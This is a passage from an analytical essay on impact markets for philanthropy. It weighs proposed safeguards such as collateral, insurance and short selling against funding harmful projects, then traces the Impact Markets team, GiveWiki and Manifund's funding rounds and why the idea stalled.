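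They therefore wanted philanthropists to fund market-building only in advance, through ordinary grants. Retro funders would promise not to buy the impact of work that led to impact markets, at least until someone had robustly solved the incentive problem. The effective altruism community would disapprove of anyone who tried to sell that impact.

The Impact Markets team objected that rewarding people who fix problems in impact markets was an important safety measure, and that a general ban would end those rewards. This is a fair point, but funders could make an exception for people who find flaws and still refuse to buy certificates for creating the market. Grants can also pay for safety research. Paying in advance would remove the chance of a large payout later, though the builders might still be reluctant to close a market they had spent years building.

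### Collateral and insurance

A forum user called harsimony proposed requiring participants in a project to put up collateral to qualify for retroactive funding. If a retro funder decided that the project had been net-negative, the funder could destroy the money. Otherwise the participants would get it back. The organisers would start with a small sum and raise it until few enough people launched net-negative projects.

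Without collateral, the malaria investor expects a profit of $2.75 million ($3.75 million minus the $1 million cost). With a 25% chance of losing the collateral, the investor would have to post $11 million to bring the expected profit down to zero. This is a lot for a $1 million project, but perhaps not impossible.

Now suppose the chance of disaster is only 1%, but the disaster would do $1 billion of harm. The project is still net-negative, with an ex ante value of about −$5 million. The investor's expected profit has risen to $3.95 million because success is more likely, and cancelling out that profit would take $395 million in collateral. The required collateral is the expected profit divided by the probability of harm, so it becomes impossibly large for rare catastrophes. Drescher acknowledged that no realistic amount would be enough for a catastrophe that ended civilisation. harsimony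 noted that large deposits would also keep out good projects. Few teams that need $5,000 for a forecasting model can lock up many times that amount.

Somebody must also be willing to take the money away. One critic expected retro funders to be reluctant to do this, because people avoid directly costing other individuals money and because it is often unclear whether a project was a bad bet.

Collateral is simplest when everyone knows in advance who the retro funder will be. harsimony suggested that if funders can appear later, founders could voluntarily post collateral to show they were serious, or funders could cut a person's reward for a good project if that person had also taken part in a harmful one. Both ideas need funders to commit beforehand. Another commenter expected traders to move to an exchange that didn't require collateral. Someone replied that the charities and final buyers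 wouldn't follow them, which is plausible if most final buyers care about the harm.

Requiring insurance would remove the need for a central body to estimate every project's dangers in advance. Under this proposal, which a commenter credited to someone called Stefan, anyone selling a certificate must have insurance that pays the full cost of any harm. Insurers, who have their own money at stake, estimate the risk beforehand, and a trusted board assesses the harm afterwards. For the malaria project, the insurer would have to charge at least $25 million (25% of $100 million), so no investor would fund it. That $25 million is the amount by which the market would otherwise overvalue the project.

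However, insurance deters a harmful project only if the founder has to buy it at the start. Take Bob again, who is equally likely to save one life or kill two people. If he can wait until he has saved the life, there is no harm left to insure and the policy costs almost nothing. If he has to buy it at the start, the premium must cover one expected death, while he can expect to earn only half the value of a life, so the project doesn't pay. But few founders know at the start that they will want to sell certificates later. For those who haven't bought a policy, the commenter who gave this example saw no alternative to having a central body estimate each project's original risks afterwards, which would be laborious.

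Insurers' losses are also limited. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it breaks even on a premium of $1 million. The distribution mismatch remains, but it is now between the insurer and the public.

Another commenter went further and proposed letting certificates turn into debts after a catastrophe. Traders would have to use their real names and be liable for more than they had deposited. On reflection, the commenter doubted that markets should price such risks at all. Traders with extreme and mistaken views usually go bankrupt eventually, but that can't be relied on for rare catastrophes that nobody has experienced.

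### Short selling and exposés

Short sellers borrow an asset and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less. A commenter in the June 2022 thread explained why people who think a project harmful would lose money by shorting its certificates to drive the price down. Suppose a net-negative project has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will be worth $1 million, and otherwise they will be worth nothing. Their expected value is $100,000, so anyone who sells them short for less will lose money on average.

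To cut off the malaria project's funding, short sellers would have to push the price of all its certificates down to $1 million. At that price, they would gain $1 million if the project ended in disaster and lose $4 million if it succeeded, for an average loss of $2.75 million. An altruist might treat that loss as a donation, but a profit-seeking trader wouldn't accept it. Short selling can correct prices when investors overestimate what funders will pay, but it can't make investors count harm that no funder will charge them for.

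There may be too little trading to support futures markets. Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, expected that most projects would need $10,000 to $100,000 to get started and that even the most successful would very rarely be worth more than $1–10 million. Drescher concluded that setting up futures markets for individual certificates would be useless.

Short sellers could do more good by publishing what they find. If one reveals a danger that reviewers overlooked, the market may remove the certificates and funders may refuse to buy them, either of which would change the payout. Drescher suggested rewarding this directly by letting people sell certificates in their exposés, much as software companies pay for bug reports. A retro funder with an interest in the market's success would buy them.

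These rewards would help with hidden risks, but in the malaria example everyone already knows the odds, so there is nothing to expose. Investors will go ahead unless the chance of finding a willing buyer falls below 27%. An exposé can also come too late to prevent the harm. Drescher also worried that short sellers would have a reason to spread fear about honest charities.

### Using several safeguards at once

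Drescher hoped to combine many imperfect fixes, never expecting a single one to be enough. Drescher wrote that together they might reduce a risk from 50% to 1% and then to 0.1%, but never to zero. For example, if reviewers caught nine out of ten net-negative projects and exposés independently stopped half of the rest, one in twenty would get through.

The safeguards probably wouldn't fail independently, though. Reviewers, retro funders and an insurance board would all be trying to judge how much harm a project could do, and all of them might miss a well-hidden danger. Drescher thought ordinary grantmakers would probably do no better in that case. That seems right if nobody suspects the danger. It seems less right if people suspect it but disagree about how serious it is, because an investor can then bet on finding a less worried buyer.

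## What the market organisers said and did

### The Impact Markets team's reply

The Impact Markets team answered the critique on the EA Forum. Drescher, who drafted the reply, wrote that the risks were real, but that giving up on impact markets because of them would be as misguided as giving up on self-driving cars because people can fool them with doctored street signs. Ofer thought the analogy would work better if the cars themselves risked a terrible accident in order to arrive sooner. That version is closer to the critics' argument, which is about what the market rewards when everyone uses it as intended.

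The team promised to finish its current contest and not to hold another in July. It would set up a working group, open to anyone, on reducing the risks, and would seek advice from people who had shown interest in the idea, including Christiano, Alexander and Buterin. It would also warn other projects, such as Optimism, about the problem.

The team was not building a decentralised market and could shut down its website at any time. It could also delete individual certificates, and it was ready to hide new ones until somebody approved them, to cap their value and to limit how often people resold them. It offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt seats on a committee that would decide which certificates to allow.

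The critics had wanted at least a weak consensus before anyone launched a market. The team pointed out that it had already launched one without such a consensus, before the critics asked for it, but said it would welcome a way to measure consensus before its next round. It also promised never to enter its own certificates in a contest it was judging. Ofer asked whether this promise still allowed the team to use the market to sell certificates for its work in building it.

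These were substantial concessions for a contest with a $10,000 budget, but they applied only to the team's current site. Ofer agreed that a market open only to invited founders and investors would be safer, and asked whether the restriction would last. In March the team had written that it was "fairly convinced" its work would one day culminate in a blockchain-based market. In June it said only that it was not currently working on one.

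Drescher also tried to write out Ofer's side of the argument in *Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets*, a dialogue between Drescher and an "Imagined Ofer". An intellectual Turing test checks whether you can state an opponent's view well enough that the opponent would accept it. Ofer did not endorse the text and published a separate answer instead of listing the differences. Drescher added a note at the top of the dialogue admitting failure.

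The dialogue is therefore poor evidence of Ofer's views, but it shows what Drescher was willing to concede. Drescher had suggested that AI companies with enormous future profits could spend some of those profits on projects that ordinary retro funders had already rewarded. The imagined Ofer asks what would stop such a company from rewarding anyone it liked. Drescher answers, "True. Nothing," and proposes keeping the idea private.

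The imagined Ofer also worries that a $1 million grant from a cryptocurrency funder might tempt the team to build an open market on a blockchain. Drescher replies that someone interested in money would not have left a well-paid software job in Switzerland for this work, and that only evidence and arguments could justify a more open market. This answers a charge of greed well, but the real critics had warned that large sums could bias even careful altruists.

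### From certificates to donor scores

No such grant tested the team's resolve. By April 2023 it had dropped certificates altogether, for three reasons that Drescher explained:

- Founders hesitated to issue certificates. They had to define their plans and contributors in some detail and promise never to sell the same impact twice, with no strong prospect of payment.
- In the United States, only accredited investors, who must pass a test of wealth or income, could legally trade certificates. The team couldn't help them find each other without breaking the rules for brokers. Solving this for one country could cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and might still fail.
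- After months of outreach, only two funders were interested, one of them Alexander. Both soon lost most of their funding because it was tied to the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

Safety was not among the reasons for the change. The replacement, GiveWiki, ranks donors by how good they are at spotting successful projects early. Each donor gets a share of the credit for a project, and the share is larger for those who gave early or gave a lot. Evaluators score the finished project, and the platform multiplies that score by each donor's share. *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, a 2023 talk, gives an example with two projects that score 200 and 100. Ash, who gave the most to the higher-scoring project, ranks first, and Alex, who gave to it first, ranks second. Other donors can then copy the top-ranked donors.

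The new system made some difference to safety. Nobody could sell a score, so the platform had little to offer investors who cared only about profit, although the team hoped that funders would offer prizes to the top donors. Scores could also go below zero, at least in principle. Drescher suggested that evaluators of a harmful project should ask how much they would pay to have it undone, which implies that its donors would lose points. But evaluators would look at a project only if its creator applied, and the creator of a project that ended in disaster would have little reason to apply.

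The team also planned to bring profit-seekers back. It intended to follow the scores with a play-money currency and eventually, if it could solve the legal problems, with credits that people could trade for dollars, much like carbon credits.

Drescher discussed possible harm separately from the reasons for dropping certificates. The team reviewed every project and removed any that seemed harmful, and Drescher was "quite confident" that this would prevent disasters on the platform. Drescher described disasters elsewhere as "black swan" risks, very damaging but highly unlikely. A commenter asked whether such disasters would still be so unlikely if the effort became extremely influential.

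The team's estimate of the benefits had the same weakness. The team multiplied a series of guesses and concluded that impact markets would probably make funding between 60 and 11,000 times as efficient. The model left out the rare and very harmful events that worried the critics. Drescher acknowledged this omission, thought the range was probably too high, and did not trust the model much.

GiveWiki attracted 46 projects, and 38 donors with a combined $391,000 to give expressed interest. But in early 2024, the team reported that it had struggled to find anyone who wanted to use the system. Many grantmakers had lost their funding, and smaller donors could find good projects without help. The team decided to keep the site running and wait until grantmakers again had more money than they could easily place.

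### Manifund's forecasting round

Manifund grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold and got further than the Impact Markets team, starting with a round it ran with Alexander in 2023. *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* set out the rules. Founders could ask for up to $20,000 for projects that would improve people's knowledge of the future. Accredited investors would buy the certificates in March, and Alexander would buy them back after 1 September.

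The pot would be three times the total investment or $20,000, whichever was less, and the organisers would divide it in proportion to how much they valued each project. If they judged three projects to be worth $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, the payouts from a $20,000 pot would be $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Alexander later reported in *Impact Market Mini Grants Update* that an anonymous donor had offered another $20,000, so the pot could reach $40,000 if there were enough good projects.

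Ofer asked on the EA Forum whether the organisers had any safeguards against risky, net-negative projects that might turn out extremely well. The organisers replied that they had chosen forecasting partly because it seemed less risky than AI or biotechnology. They said that if they ran a broader round, they would publish their thoughts on the problem, probably including a commitment not to reward projects that had seemed risky when proposed, and maybe a ban on some extremely risky projects. They were prepared to take the same steps in this round if necessary.

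This was a sensible answer for a small trial, but a forecasting project can be dangerous too. One of Ofer's examples was a project to predict which machine-learning techniques would be most transformative. Manifund also allowed projects outside forecasting, and projects that cost more than $20,000, if founders could find other backers. Those projects carried a warning that investors might lose money.

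Investors funded 18 projects with $33,220. In October, five judges, including Alexander, valued the results, and the organisers offered to buy each project's certificates at the median valuation. At those prices, only one project made a profit for investors: Max Morawski's workshops on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. He had planned for about ten students, and 60 came. One investor had bought the whole project for $300 and received $7,500.

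Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifund then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked, so three of the 18 were profitable. The total payout was about $31,000.

Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. The market had worked, and nobody had found a loophole that let them take all the money, but Alexander and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices. Investors had put about $8,000, most of it from a relative of the project's founder, into subsidising betting on the prediction market Polymarket. The judges didn't think this was very useful. Nobody had invested in *The Base Rate Times*, a news-style display of forecasts, because its founder had asked for a valuation of $20,000. The judges later valued it at $6,000.

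These mistakes are also relevant to the critique, which depends on investors being able to predict what retro funders will pay for. Investors who predict badly will be worse at profiting from harmful gambles, but also worse at finding good projects that ordinary funders miss.

The judges' most revealing disagreement was over Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges gave it fairly low valuations. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, valued it at $50,000, which Alexander said was more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. Abramovitch thought it would turn out to be worth either a great deal or nothing. Because the organisers used the median, they offered $1,000. (Alexander also let the investors hold on to their certificates and try to sell them later for up to $10,000.)

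The case illustrates Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's point about generous buyers, though nobody suggested that Mehta's project was harmful. If Abramovitch had been a retro funder with $50,000 to spend, the certificates would have been worth $50,000, whatever the other four thought. The organisers removed the mechanism that the critics considered most dangerous when they took the median of a fixed panel, but an open market has no such panel.

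### The 2024 round

The next round covered much more than forecasting. It was part of ACX Grants, the programme that Alexander runs through the blog Astral Codex Ten, and it offered investors more than 50 proposals in fields including biotechnology, AI alignment, education and climate. Five possible retro funders had expressed interest. They were the next round of ACX Grants, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, the Animal Welfare Fund, and two funds that support work on humanity's long-term survival, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together the five gave away roughly $5–33 million a year, but they had not promised to spend that much on certificates.

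The organisers had promised their fuller thoughts for a broader round like this one, but they don't seem to have published them. In its announcement, Manifund neither banned extremely risky projects nor committed to refusing those that had looked risky at the start. Manifund told prospective retro funders that it was up to them how to value projects.

Alexander described a pricing rule that could have been a safeguard. If a fund would have given $20,000 in advance to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 for the certificates after a success. Under this rule, a fund would pay nothing for the malaria project, because it would have offered nothing in advance. But the fund would have to remember how the project looked before it succeeded. A commenter noticed that Manifund's own example follows a different rule, in which the Good Foundation pays the full $18,000 that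 it thinks a result was worth.

Alexander had already given direct grants to some applicants and offered the market to the rest. Investors were therefore choosing among projects that one careful funder had passed over, similar to the projects in Ofer's thought experiment, which no ordinary funder chose. One commenter saw this as an advantage, because an investor who made money would have shown better judgement than the original grantmaker. That holds for projects rejected as too expensive or unlikely to work. But if a grantmaker rejected a project as too dangerous, a profit might only mean that the investor got lucky.

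Returns in this round had to stay in charity, so people who wanted to get rich had no reason to take part, but the rule didn't make anyone pay for harm. An investor who put $1 million into the malaria project could still expect $3.75 million to give away, and would lose only $1 million if everyone got cancer. A conscientious donor would refuse to invest anyway, but one who mainly wanted more money for a favourite cause would have the same incentive as a speculator.

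### Why the rounds are a weak test

Nobody appears to have identified a harmful project in any of these rounds. The known failures were more ordinary, such as a participant in the 2023 round who admitted that they had released none of the promised code, data or research paper, and had overestimated how much time $540 could buy.

This is mildly reassuring, but the critics were worried about projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff. In the 2023 round, no project could earn more than $40,000 however much good it did, so a dangerous project with a huge potential upside had little financial appeal. The judges were also valuing about six months' work, which gave ex ante and ex post values less time to diverge. Even if each of the 18 projects had carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe would have been 83% (0.99^18). The 2024 round included riskier fields, but its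 projects were still mostly small.

In 2022, the Impact Markets team hoped to learn from small experiments whether the system encouraged harmful actions. Ofer objected that the team would learn little, because usually nobody can tell whether a project on existential risk helped or hurt. The results so far fit that objection, as the organisers have learned a lot about pricing, investors and paperwork but very little about catastrophic risk.

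### Why the idea stalled

In its review of 2023, Manifund rated its certificates seven out of ten and described them as working but "not yet hitting product/market fit". By then it had completed two rounds and started three more. One of its founders was gloomier in *What happened to impact markets?*, written in June 2026 or later. The founder had proposed a session on the subject at a conference where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers, and nobody signed up.

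Manifund had hoped to prove the value of impact markets through small demonstrations, but the founder concluded that this "didn't pan out". Small rounds weren't worth the complication, because few people have the skill and time to assess early projects, and coordinating everyone takes a lot of work. Charitable founders could also get many of the same benefits from an ordinary company, which can sell shares to early backers and receive prizes from large funders under well-established law.

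The delay between investment and results also left Manifund with nothing to do for six months after the first investors bought their certificates. During that time Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals a budget to award as grants. This became Manifund's main business. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that $5.1 million has been distributed through 331 grants, more than 160 times what the 2023 forecasting round paid out.

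The founder did not mention the argument about harmful projects, and Drescher had not given it as a reason for abandoning certificates. The critique did lead the Impact Markets team to promise a pause and more safeguards, but the organisers cited law, money and effort when explaining why the markets stayed small.

Manifund's site still explains how to fund a project through certificates, and its founder called impact markets the best system known for coordinating philanthropy at scale. For now, though, Manifund plans to build demonstrations with fake dollars and publish estimates of which funders have had the most impact. Under the post, the founder added that the next month's plans were not "full steam ahead on impact markets". *Regranting in 2026* (2026) already estimates returns on past grants, though nobody can trade or cash in these returns. One estimate is a tenfold return on early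 support for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

Manifund now hopes to bring impact markets to AI safety, one of the fields that worried Ofer and Cotton-Barratt most. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) describes how this would have worked for Timaeus, a research group that raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving. If Timaeus deserves a fifth of the credit, its share would be $32 million, about 53 times what it raised in 2023, and the regrantors' stake would be worth $7.6 million.

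That calculation measures what a later funder was willing to pay. Nobody has suggested that Timaeus's work did harm, but if it had made AI more dangerous without Coefficient Giving noticing, the return would still be 53-fold.
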